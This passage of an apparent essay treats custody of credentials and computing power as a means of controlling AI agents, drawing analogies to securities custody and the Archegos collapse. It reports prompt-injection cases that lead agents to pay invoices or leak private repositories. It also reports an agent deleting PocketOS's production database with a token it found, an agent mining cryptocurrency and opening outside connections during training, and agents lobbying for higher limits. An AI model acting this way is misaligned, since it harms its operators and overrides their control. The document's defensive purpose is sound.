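| What the agent has | A key that works until someone cancels it | Access for one task that expires within minutes or hours | A handle that only the broker accepts |
| What an attacker who takes over the agent can do | Anything the key allows | Anything the token allows, until it expires | Any operation the broker will perform for this agent |
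| What an attacker can do with a copy afterwards | Use it from any computer until someone cancels it | Nothing after it expires | Nothing after the session ends |
| What the company needs | Very little | A service that issues tokens, and outside services that accept narrow ones | A broker that understands each operation and stays online |

The choice between giving the agent a narrow token and having a broker hold the credential often depends on what the outside service offers. If it offers only broad keys, a broker can hold the key and refuse most of the operations the key allows. If it offers narrow tokens, the broker can hold those instead, which limits the damage from a mistake in the broker's rules.

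A broker also concentrates risk, much as a custodian bank does, because an attacker who breaks into it may get the credentials of every agent it serves. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, detected unauthorised access to keys its users had stored there and advised them to replace the keys.

### The confused deputy

A broker can keep a key secret and still use it for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Tymshare let the compiler write to its own directory to keep usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records.

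Customers could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had two sources of authority, the customer's permissions and its own, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. One obvious fix, a ban on writing to the billing file, would have left other sensitive files exposed. Another, a ban on writing to the whole directory, would have blocked people with a good reason to write there.

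A credential broker can make the same mistake. It has the company's permission to use a key, and it takes requests from an agent that may be following a stranger's instructions. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without saying that the user only wanted a summary. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. Keeping that credential in a broker would not have helped if the broker had only checked which agent was asking.

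The requester can also be an insider. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access, so it can reveal them. The broker should therefore require that both the agent and the person it is working for have permission. Silverlock's design does this by limiting each task to actions that both are permitted to take.

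In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) found the same weakness in three popular toolkits for building agents. All three control which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a request are authorised. An agent with permission to update the account that receives a shop's income can therefore replace it with an attacker's account. In a demonstration with simulated payments, one toolkit carried out that change. A fixed program that compared the account number with an approved list blocked the change.

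Better models reduce the danger but don't eliminate it. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the attacker's action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. A broker that relied on the model to detect the attack would still have failed often.

### Permission for one object and one action

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object that also carries permission to do something specific with it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to write to the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to change the billing records would have no capability to supply for that file, and could not get the compiler to change it just by naming it.

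In the glove example, the broker could issue a handle that only lets the agent read order 1182. The agent couldn't use it to read another customer's order or change the delivery address. Text in a malicious email might lead the agent to try, but the attempt would fail because the handle doesn't permit those actions.

Capabilities are also useful when one agent gives work to another. In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), an agent can pass on a narrower version of its capability but can't add permissions to it. Cancelling a capability also cancels every one derived from it, so a helper can't continue after the user has stopped the main task.

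Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with 45 attacks, such as a contract with a hidden instruction to send its confidential clauses to an outside address. Two openly available models attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the cases, and the control blocked every attempt. In a separate test of 90 longer conversations, it cut the leakage rate from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

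They also proved that a control that checks neither the content nor the quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can see. For example, an agent with permission to comment on a public website can put a trade secret in a comment. To prevent this, a person or program has to read the comment before it is posted.

### Which design would have saved the PocketOS database?

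The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token that nobody had given it for the task. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token, and found one for managing web domains in an unrelated file. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

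In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting provider, Railway, says the token had access to the customer's whole account, the broadest level it offers. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway concedes that the choice wasn't obvious. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the volume at once.

Crane wrote his post while PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Railway later recovered the database, and that Crane confirmed this. The lasting harm was therefore smaller than it first appeared, though the car rental firms had already spent a weekend without their bookings.

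Choosing Railway's narrowest token might not have prevented the deletion. In *Empty Pockets*, a writer for The Daily WTF, a blog about software failures, created one and found that it could do anything within one environment. Railway's *Public API* describes the tokens that customers create by the resources they can reach, with no limits on particular operations. A token created to manage the live system's domains could therefore also delete its database.

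An expiry time would probably have helped. Railway's *Login and Tokens* describes a token for outside applications that expires after an hour. If the stored token had been of this kind, the agent could not have used it more than an hour after it was issued. But an agent with a fresh token and the same broad permissions could still have deleted the database.

A broker that could only add and remove domains would have stopped the deletion, whatever the token's age or permissions, provided the broker met two conditions.

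- **The broker has the only copy of the token.** If PocketOS had used a broker but left the token in the file, the agent could have gone around the broker. *aiAuthZ* (2026) recommends removing all long-lived credentials from the agent's computer and blocking every network connection except the one to the broker.
- **The broker reads the whole request.** Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, describes a broker that adds a secret only if the website, the type of request and the path in the web address match a rule. This is safer than checking the website alone, but such a rule would be too coarse for Railway. Railway's interface receives all operations at one address, and the name of the operation is in the body of the request. A broker would have to check the body, as *CapSeal* does.

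Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. A delay like this is a good safeguard for any service that stores data, because it works even when a customer has chosen the wrong token and has no broker.

### Where the comparison with securities weakens

A share can be in only one account at a time. If a thief moves 10,000 shares out of a pension fund's account, the balance falls by 10,000, and anyone who reconciles the records can see the difference. But a thief who copies a key leaves the original in place and working, so an owner who checks that it is still there will find nothing wrong. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for software developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, according to Ganesan. The malicious versions searched for credentials using AI tools already installed on those machines.

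A depository knows which bank or broker holds each share, but nobody keeps a similar record of who has copies of a password. Kenney and colleagues explain that a key pasted into a chat may end up in the conversation history, logs, error messages, the agent's memory and the code it writes. The service's own log shows when someone used the key, but if a thief uses the same key as the agent, the log may attribute the thief's requests to the agent.

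A custodian cannot make disclosed data, such as a customer list, secret again, whereas a European depositary that loses a fund's shares must replace them with identical ones. In another case from 2025, a malicious post in a public GitHub project caused an agent to read its user's private projects and publish their contents. The user could delete what the agent had published, but not the copies that readers had made. A broker would have prevented this only if its rules had kept the agent from reading private projects and writing to public ones in the same task.

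Custody of a key therefore has to prevent more of the harm in advance than custody of shares does. A weekly statement and a solvent custodian can make up for some weaknesses in protecting shares, but if someone misuses a key to a customer list, the damage may be permanent before the statement arrives.

### What expiry, rotation and hardware can restore

Unlike the owner of stolen shares, a company whose key is stolen can cancel it and issue a new one, which is called rotating the key. Rotation makes every copy of the old key useless at once, even if nobody knows where the copies are. If a company rotates a key every 30 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average. With a token that lasts an hour, the average is 30 minutes.

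Rotating a key is easier with a broker, because the company replaces it in only one place. If twenty agents hold their own copies, changing the key may interrupt all of them, so companies are tempted to put it off.

Sealing keys in hardware makes them very difficult to copy. Ganesan proposes giving each agent a separate key for each service, held inside a security chip that signs requests but never releases the key. If the chip failed, a counter that numbers each request would help reveal a copy. Suppose someone copies the key when the counter is at 50 and makes three requests, numbered 51 to 53. The real agent's next request is also number 51, so the service can tell that the key has been copied and cancel it.

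The counter reveals the copy only after the thief has used it and the real agent has then made another request. The design also assumes that attackers do not have administrator control of the computer, and Ganesan has not built a full version of it. Like a crypto wallet, the chip prevents copying but doesn't by itself limit what the agent can ask it to sign.

Credential rotation and secure hardware can't protect data that has already leaked. In Silverlock's proposal, the system closes the connections through which an agent could leak data, then gives it the data. In his example, an agent compares a payment company's report with a firm's private ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Before the agent gets the ledgers, the system cuts its connections to the payment company and to outside support staff. The agent can still post the summary, but the other connections stay closed until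 a new task begins. The method will block some legitimate work, but that is often better than an irreversible leak because a company can repeat a blocked task.

### Standards for agent identity

Existing standards cover many parts of these designs. OAuth can exchange a broad token for a narrower one. An extension called DPoP ties a token to a second key, as in Silverlock's design. With each request, DPoP sends a proof that covers the request's type and address but not its body, so at Railway it could not distinguish adding a domain from deleting a volume. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token specify permitted actions in much more detail. It would have helped PocketOS only if Railway had supported it and PocketOS had requested the right limits.

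In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked how to apply such standards to agents. Its paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), considers several standards, including OAuth; SPIFFE, which gives programs their own cryptographic identities; and SCIM, which could create and cancel agents' identities across many systems. The NCCoE also asked how companies should issue, replace and revoke agents' keys, and how to give an agent only the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

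*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE has published a summary of them and continues to take comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The NCCoE plans a practical guide with working examples, but the project is still at the consultation stage.

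The project starts with agents inside companies, where the employer can give each agent its own identity and block it from using employees' passwords. Consumers' agents are harder to control. NIST says that when a person shares a password with an agent, a business may struggle to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of looking for ways to give consumers' agents their own credentials. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

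## Can computing power be held in custody?

An AI agent that needs processors for an experiment does not have to run the machines itself. It can send a program to someone who does, and get the results back. Three parties usually share control of the machines:

- **The data-centre owner** has the hardware, the power supply and the network connections. In the cloud, this is a company such as Amazon or Google that rents its machines to others.
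- **The account holder** is the customer who rents the machines. Its administrators choose which machines to start, who may use them and how much to spend.
- **The scheduler** is a program that decides which job runs on which machine, and when. Its administrators set the rules for a cluster, which is a group of linked computers that many users share.

The owner can suspend the account, its administrators can shut down machines, and the scheduler can end a single job, all without the agent's cooperation. But an agent with the account's administrator key can start machines, raise its own limits and delete records, so the company should keep that key with a credential broker.

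### Requesting work from a scheduler

Universities already separate using a computing cluster from running it. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) describes how. A user logs in to a shared front-end machine, called a login node, and submits a job that specifies how many processors it needs and for how long. The job waits in a queue until the scheduler finds room for it, and every job has a time limit.

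AI agents are now heavy users of such systems. On a Harvard cluster in July 2026, people who ran coding agents were 19.5% of users but submitted 55.8% of jobs and used 42.7% of the hours on GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The cluster received roughly 270,000 jobs a day over 26 days. Staff could not read them all, so a program has to make the routine decisions.

A company can combine four controls:

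- **Quotas** limit how many GPUs an agent may use at once and how many GPU-hours it may use in a week. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.
- **Job approval** tests each request against the mandate before it enters the queue, and refers large requests to a person.
- **Network limits** determine which other computers a running job can contact.
- **Account suspension** blocks new jobs and cancels those that are waiting or running.

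The agent needs very few powers over the scheduler. *HPC-vQPU* (2026) describes software, with no AI in it, that runs simulated quantum processors on a shared cluster. The software can submit a job, check whether the job is still active, and retrieve the record after it ends. It cannot change the scheduler's settings or see everyone else's jobs. An AI agent would also benefit from being able to cancel its own jobs, because agents cancel jobs often. At Harvard, agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people.

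Approving a job before it starts is a weak control if nobody monitors it while it runs. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) compares several systems that check an agent's credit, time limit or choice of machines. One of them, on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, gives the agent no command line and accepts only fixed templates that have passed a trial run. All of the systems stop checking when the scheduler accepts the job, so a program approved as a training run can do something else an hour later.

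An agent that can start a long calculation on the login node can bypass the scheduler, because the calculation never enters the queue and no quota applies to it. Shared accounts cause a different problem. At Harvard, agents and people used the same accounts, so Zheng and colleagues had to use the chain of programs that led to each command to infer whether an agent or a person had run it. If a company gives each agent its own account, it can set a separate quota for each agent and suspend one without locking out an employee.

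### An experiment that needs 48 GPU-hours

Suppose the company from the earlier examples has a second agent that forecasts demand for supplies. The agent plans to train a new forecasting model and compare it with the old one. The company lets the agent use up to 8 GPUs at once and 200 GPU-hours a week, with a 12-hour limit on each job.

1. The agent writes the training program and requests 8 GPUs for up to 6 hours, or 48 GPU-hours. It names the sales data it needs and a folder for the results.
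2. A control program checks the request against the limits and reserves 48 hours of the quota, so that the agent can't promise the same hours to another job.
3. The scheduler starts the job when 8 GPUs are free. The job can read the sales data and write to the results folder, but it has no administrator rights and no internet connection.
4. Training finishes after 4 hours. The job has used 32 GPU-hours, and the scheduler returns the other 16 to the quota. If the job had still been running after 6 hours, the scheduler would have ended it.
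5. A program checks the results folder and gives the agent the accuracy figures. The trained model stays in the company's storage.
6. Staff compare the scheduler's record of the job with the agent's report and the cloud provider's bill.

If a GPU-hour costs $3, the agent can waste at most $600 a week. If staff read the records weekly and need a day to stop the agent, it might use up two weekly quotas, worth $1,200.

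*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that worked under similar rules for about ten weeks while designing an image-recognition model. The agent chose the experiments and wrote the code, but it could run them only through a shared cluster's scheduler. It submitted about 150 jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Its written instructions prohibited training on the login node, repeatedly querying the scheduler and running more than one job at a time. A company with less trust in its agent should enforce such rules in the cluster's settings.

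The experiments also show why a single time limit is awkward. The median substantial job took about two and a half hours, but the longest took six days. A 12-hour limit would have allowed most of the work but stopped the final test of the design on a large set of images. The company could keep the 12-hour limit for routine jobs and have a person approve longer ones.

### Spending alerts and hard limits

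Companies that rent cloud machines often set a budget in dollars instead of a quota in hours. Many of these budgets only send a warning. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates the figures behind its budget alerts up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. If an agent starts 100 GPUs at $3 an hour just after an update, it can spend up to $3,600 before the next update. Somebody then has to read the alert and shut down the machines.

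AWS can also act when a budget passes its threshold. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, a customer can have it block new machines or act on particular running ones, automatically or after a person approves. Automatic action avoids the wait for a person to respond, but the figures that trigger it are still delayed.

A hard limit stops the spending itself, though the large providers differ in what they stop:

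- **Amazon.** AWS is introducing a monthly spend limit, so far for a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources. Only the project's owners can change the limit.
- **Google.** Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly cap that covers one service in one project. It blocks new requests to that service but lets requests in progress finish. It is available for four services, and machines and storage that the customer already rents keep running and costing money.
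- **Microsoft.** Microsoft's *Azure spending limit* applies to free accounts and others that come with credit, and shuts down the customer's services when the credit runs out. Customers who pay as they go cannot set one.
- **OpenAI.** The limit in OpenAI's *Spend limits* covers the use of its models, including the model behind an agent. At an alert threshold, requests continue. At a hard limit, OpenAI refuses them.

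Google and OpenAI both warn that their spending limits take effect with some delay, so the final bill can exceed the limit. Google therefore suggests setting the limit slightly below the most the customer is willing to pay.

The name of a setting does not show whether it blocks requests once spending reaches the limit. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a monthly limit on OpenAI projects because requests beyond it "will be rejected". But documentation quoted in the OpenAI forum discussion *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* called the monthly budget a soft threshold, and requests continued past it. OpenAI now offers both kinds of limit. A company can find out which one it has by setting a very low limit on a test project and exceeding it.

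The strictest design checks the cost before any work starts. Amazon's quantum computing service refuses to create a task that would exceed the remaining budget, according to AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025). A scheduler can do the same for a job with a fixed maximum length, as in the 48-hour example, but not for a rented machine with no end date, which has no maximum cost.

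A shared credential can hide which agent is spending money. Anthropic offers companies a gateway that sends all their developers' requests to its models using one credential. It warns that one runaway group of agents could spend the whole organisation's allowance, so the gateway checks every request against a separate cap for each developer or group.

Hard limits can cause damage. If a customer does nothing for 90 days after AWS pauses a project, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. About four days before a project would reach its limit, an optional AWS control stops whatever costs the most. For one AI service, this means deleting the customer's custom model, which the customer must then retrain. Lifting a limit can also be risky. Someone who manually lifts a Google cap disables it for the rest of the month unless they also raise the budget. Anyone allowed to change a limit should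 therefore know what happens when it takes effect.

### Computing power is used up as the agent uses it

Nobody can return GPU-hours that an agent has already used, whereas a court can order a thief to return stolen shares. A cloud provider could credit the customer with new hours to make up for the cost, but that wouldn't undo whatever the agent did with the old ones.

Revoking an agent's computing quota does not undo what the agent has already done with it. If the agent used its computing time to find a weakness in another company's software, it still has that information after its operator cuts it off. If it mined cryptocurrency, the coins are at an address the operator doesn't control. The agent, or whoever holds the coins, could use them to rent machines from another provider, where the operator's quota does not apply.

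An agent might also copy a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on other machines indefinitely. Limiting how much data the agent's jobs can send out helps because large models take up so much space. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying it would take 140 days, which gives staff time to notice. The same limit doesn't protect a password, which fits in a few bytes.

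A custodian of computing power has to control what a job does while it is running. A bank that holds shares can mostly ignore what the manager is thinking and focus on where the shares go. But a scheduler that only counts hours can't distinguish a harmful job from a useful one, because both can use the same number of hours.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

An Alibaba-affiliated team reported a case of this kind in *Let It Flow* (2025). The team was training an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The agent could run code in a restricted environment. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

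The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining, and in one case it had opened a connection that could have let an outside computer control the server. None of its tasks called for either.

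The match between the two sets of records is good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but it doesn't show why. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning, though the agent may also have been repeating patterns from code it was trained on. The team does not report how many GPU-hours it lost or whether anyone received any coins.

A quota would probably not have prevented the mining, because the agent used GPUs that the team had already assigned to the training run. The mining did not show up in the training curves, which show how well the model is learning. The team found out from the firewall, which kept its own record of the traffic. In the first section's terms, that record was an independent statement, and comparing it with the training logs was a reconciliation.

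The firewall detected the agent's activity but did not prevent it. Stricter network limits could have prevented most of the harm, since a miner has to contact an outside network to get paid. The training environment already had rules about outgoing traffic, but some of the agent's traffic still reached the firewall. The team responded mainly by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This may make the agent less likely to try again, but a company that wants a firm limit also needs to block every outside connection that the training does not require.

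### The cloud provider as outside custodian

A cloud provider physically controls the machines and keeps its own records of their use. On this basis, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *Governing Through the Cloud* for requiring providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. They wanted to help governments oversee AI developers, but a company could use the same powers to restrain an agent.

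How well a cloud provider could act as custodian depends on what it can see. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider already knows which machines a customer has rented and for how long, which the customer can hardly falsify. It also measures power use and network traffic, and some providers record how busy each processor is. From these, it can estimate how much computing a job has used and whether the job is a large training run. It normally can't see the customer's code or data, because cloud services deliberately keep them private. It can close an account, but in 2024 it could not shut down a specific model without inspecting the customer's work.

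Later research has made it easier for a provider to tell what its chips are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considered power use alone too vague to distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), however, Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they could separate training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not used to train their classifier.

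Such a measurement might reveal that an agent is mining cryptocurrency during a job it described as training. It would not distinguish training a demand-forecasting model from training a model to write fraudulent emails. Also, the 97% figure applies to operators who are not trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues expected that customers could disguise their work if they let it run somewhat slower, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer can also divide the work among several providers.

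Closer inspection would conflict with privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider even identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with some privacy rules. Checking the content of confidential work might require hardware that can prove facts about a job without revealing its data, and that hardware needs further development. For an ordinary company, it is better for the provider to enforce the limit on total computing power and keep the records, while the company's own staff, who are entitled to read the code, inspect it.

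US export law now places some of this responsibility on the companies that supply and operate the machines. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provide this much to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

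A rule from BIS, a bureau of the US Commerce Department, is meant to stop customers from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country (BIS, 2026). An earlier US rule in the Federal Register required some licence applicants to list remote users linked to China and seven other places. Both rules reflect the fact that a company can benefit from a chip without possessing it.

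The November rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, the two things a provider can check most easily. It applies regardless of what the customer's programs do. A customer might also stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres, although the rule adds together the computing power of centres that operate as one.

### AI developers that run their own clusters

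An AI developer that runs agents on its own cluster has self-custody. The same company chooses the experiments, owns the machines, administers the scheduler and keeps the records. Heim and colleagues argued that such a developer should not escape oversight by classing its use of computing power as internal. They also noted that several leading developers had close partnerships with their cloud providers. Such a provider has less reason to suspend an important customer.

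The developer can still separate duties among its staff. One team can run the agents while another controls the scheduler, the network and the logs. The Alibaba case suggests that this can work within a corporate group, since the firewall came from Alibaba's own cloud business. But managers can overrule an internal team, and they have a strong reason to do so when the developer is in a hurry and loses money on expensive chips that sit idle until someone approves a job. The separation also fails if the agents maintain the cluster's software, because an agent that can edit the scheduler can raise its own quota, much as FTX's programmers exempted Alameda from the exchange's limits.

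An outside check could be modeled on the extra control report that the SEC requires when an investment adviser's affiliate holds client assets. An auditor would test the cluster's controls and compare its records with evidence that the developer's agents cannot alter. Computing power suits part of this comparison well because a cluster's capacity is fixed. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs provides 1.68 million GPU-hours in a week. If the scheduler's records show 1.5 million GPU-hours of work and 100,000 of idle time or repairs, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other 80,000.

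The auditor could also measure the power draw of chips that the records list as idle. Neither test would reveal an agent that misused GPUs the scheduler had properly assigned to it, as the agent in the Alibaba case did. The auditor would need the network records and a sample of the code the agents ran to detect such misuse.

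## How much power stays with the agent, and how much passes to the custodian?

If a custodian carries out every instruction within the mandate, the agent has practical power over the assets and the custodian has only formal possession. For example, if a company's payment service pays for any order under $500, the agent still chooses the supplier, the price and the goods. On most days, the company would get the same purchases if the agent held the money itself.

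In *The Separation of Ownership and Control* (1931), Means distinguished an owner's interests in a company, such as a claim on its profits, from the owner's powers over it. Few people had made this distinction because the same person usually had both. But a child who owns a business has an important interest in it and almost no power over it.

In 1932 Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle published a book applying this idea to large American corporations, which shareholders owned and managers ran. Dissent's *The Corporation in America* summarises their view that shareholders' only real power was to sell their shares, and that the fear of losing shareholders' confidence restrained managers very imperfectly. In *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, Cheffins and Bank (2009) review later research that challenges this view. They accept that ownership patterns varied a great deal, but still consider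 the separation of ownership from control a suitable reference point.

Custody divides the same bundle of rights among three parties. The company has the interest in the money, the agent chooses how to spend it, and the payment service holds it. If ownership doesn't guarantee control, the payment service might not control the money just because it holds it.

### Archegos controlled shares that its banks held

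Archegos Capital Management, the private investment firm of Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021 and cost Wall Street banks more than $10 billion, according to Reuters' *Archegos’ Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud* (2026). Archegos took most of its positions through contracts called total return swaps. A typical one works like this:

1. Archegos asks a bank for exposure to $1 billion of a company's shares and pays a deposit, known as initial margin, of $75 million.
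2. The bank buys $1 billion of the shares to cover its side of the contract, and holds them itself.
3. If the shares rise by 10%, the bank owes Archegos $100 million. If they fall by 10%, Archegos owes the bank $100 million. Archegos also pays the bank for financing.
4. If Archegos can't pay, the bank keeps the deposit and sells the shares. After a 10% fall it is $25 million short, or more if its own selling pushes the price down further.

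The banks held the shares, but Archegos's decisions determined which ones they bought. By 24 March 2021 Hwang effectively controlled more than half of the freely traded shares of the media company Viacom, according to the indictment described in *Four Charged In Connection With Multi-Billion Dollar Collapse Of Archegos Capital Management* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Prosecutors alleged that nobody outside Archegos knew this, including the banks that held the stock. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals* counts at least ten firms on the other side of the swaps, each of which could see little or nothing of the others' contracts.

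Hwang typically bought shares directly until he had almost 5% of a company, then switched to swaps to avoid disclosing his holdings, according to Financial Advisor's *Archegos Founder Bill Hwang Hit With Criminal Charges*. The SEC (2022) alleged that he used some of the swaps purely to drive prices up, and that Archegos's exposure grew from $10 billion to $160 billion in a year. When prices fell, the companies at the centre of the scheme lost more than $100 billion of market value within days. A judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison for fraud (Neumeister, *Archegos founder Bill Hwang sentenced to 18 years for fraud*, 2024).

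Archegos is good evidence that a decider can do enormous damage without holding the assets. But its power came from bank financing, which an ordinary custody arrangement doesn't provide. With a 7.5% deposit, each dollar Archegos put up controlled more than $13 of shares. The supply agent can spend only money the company already has, up to its cap.

### What possession still gave the banks

Defenders of separation can reply that it stops the decider from taking the assets outright, leaves a record outside the decider's control, and lets someone revoke the decider's authority. Separation did all three to some extent at Archegos.

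Archegos could not move the banks' shares to an account of its own. Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, had an Archegos portfolio worth about $21 billion that March. It still had shares to sell when Archegos defaulted, so it lost about $5.5 billion, much less than their full value.

Credit Suisse also had records of how much it might lose if Archegos defaulted. Its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), an investigation that its board commissioned, states that the bank's estimate was just under $530 million by August 2020, against a limit of $20 million. Staff partly discounted the estimate because the bank had recently changed how it calculated it, but a separate simulation of a market crash also showed losses far above the limit set for that test.

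Revoking a decider's power limits what it can do next, but losses from its earlier decisions may continue. Credit Suisse could end its swaps with Archegos on any day. It declared a default on 26 March 2021, which stopped Archegos from trading but left its existing positions open. Archegos had estimated that selling its whole portfolio would take two weeks to a month.

An AI agent's mandate should therefore limit commitments as well as payments. If the supply agent signs a two-year contract for $4,000 a month, the first payment is within its $5,000 daily cap, but the company owes $96,000 in total. Suspending the agent the next morning would not cancel the contract.

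### One agent that acts for thousands of companies

A cap on each customer's agent doesn't limit what many copies of the agent do together. If 10,000 companies use the same purchasing agent, each with a cap of $5,000 a day, the copies can together spend $50 million a day. If a news report about an epidemic leads them all to buy gloves on the same morning, the price will jump and hospitals may run out. Every order is within its mandate, and each payment service sees only one customer buying gloves.

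Archegos deliberately hid the size of its total position from its banks, but the combined purchases of identical agents could go unnoticed without anyone planning it. The developer may be able to see the total if the agents run on its servers. Otherwise, payment services would have to report the agents' purchases to someone who can add them up. Daily totals for each type of product would reveal a rush on gloves without exposing what each company bought.

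### When the custodian wants to keep its client

In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse to lower the deposits it required on swaps, which averaged 20%, saying that another bank required less. Credit Suisse agreed to 7.5%. The bank took comfort from its right to raise the deposits again, but the investigators called such protections "illusory", because the bank's business side seemed unwilling to use them "for fear of alienating the client".

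Credit Suisse loosened its limits in the same way. In July 2020 the simulated crash showed a loss of $828 million, against a limit of $250 million. The bank then agreed to use a milder "Bad Week" scenario, but Archegos still exceeded the limit. The bank later doubled the limit to $500 million.

The new head of the Credit Suisse unit that set margin deposits had spent several years selling services to Archegos. In February 2021 engineers told him that Archegos would have to deposit another $3 billion if the bank applied the rules for Archegos's ordinary share purchases to its swaps as well. He asked for a less demanding proposal, which came to about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored it. Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse returned $2.4 billion of excess margin to Archegos. Both the business and the risk department had approved the payments.

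Prosecutors said Archegos lied to its banks about the size of its positions and how much cash it had. Investigators hired by Credit Suisse's board agreed that Archegos had probably deceived the bank, but found that staff had ample information to act anyway. The investigators may have been kinder to the board than to the staff, but the bank had little reason to exaggerate its own carelessness.

An AI agent could also persuade its custodian without lying, for example by showing that it has saved the company $30,000 this year and that a higher cap would save more. That argument can't sway a fixed program, but it can sway the managers who set the program's limits, particularly if their bonuses depend on the savings. A manager who gains nothing from the agent's work should decide on any increase, and temporary increases should expire automatically. Credit Suisse repeatedly gave Archegos extra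 time to meet one of its conditions, once as long as five months.

An agent can also become too useful to suspend, even if it never asks for anything. Suppose the company notices something odd and has to decide whether to stop the agent for a day while staff investigate. Stopping it makes financial sense if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the agent is faulty, L is what a faulty agent would lose in a day, and C is the cost of a day without it. With L at $5,000 and C at $250, a suspicion of just over 5% justifies stopping the agent. If the company has since dismissed its buyers and a day without orders costs $4,000, it needs to be more than 80% sure. Once C exceeds $5,000, stopping the agent costs more than it saves even if everyone knows it is faulty.

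Credit Suisse's staff worried about C, warning that a sudden increase in deposits could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". They badly underestimated L. A company can keep C low by having a backup, either staff who can place urgent orders during a suspension or a second agent from another developer, and by rehearsing a suspension a few times a year.

### The custodian's own power

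On the evening of 25 March 2021, Archegos asked its banks not to declare a default while it sold its positions slowly. They refused, and within a day control over the positions had passed from Archegos, which had chosen them, to the banks, which held the shares.

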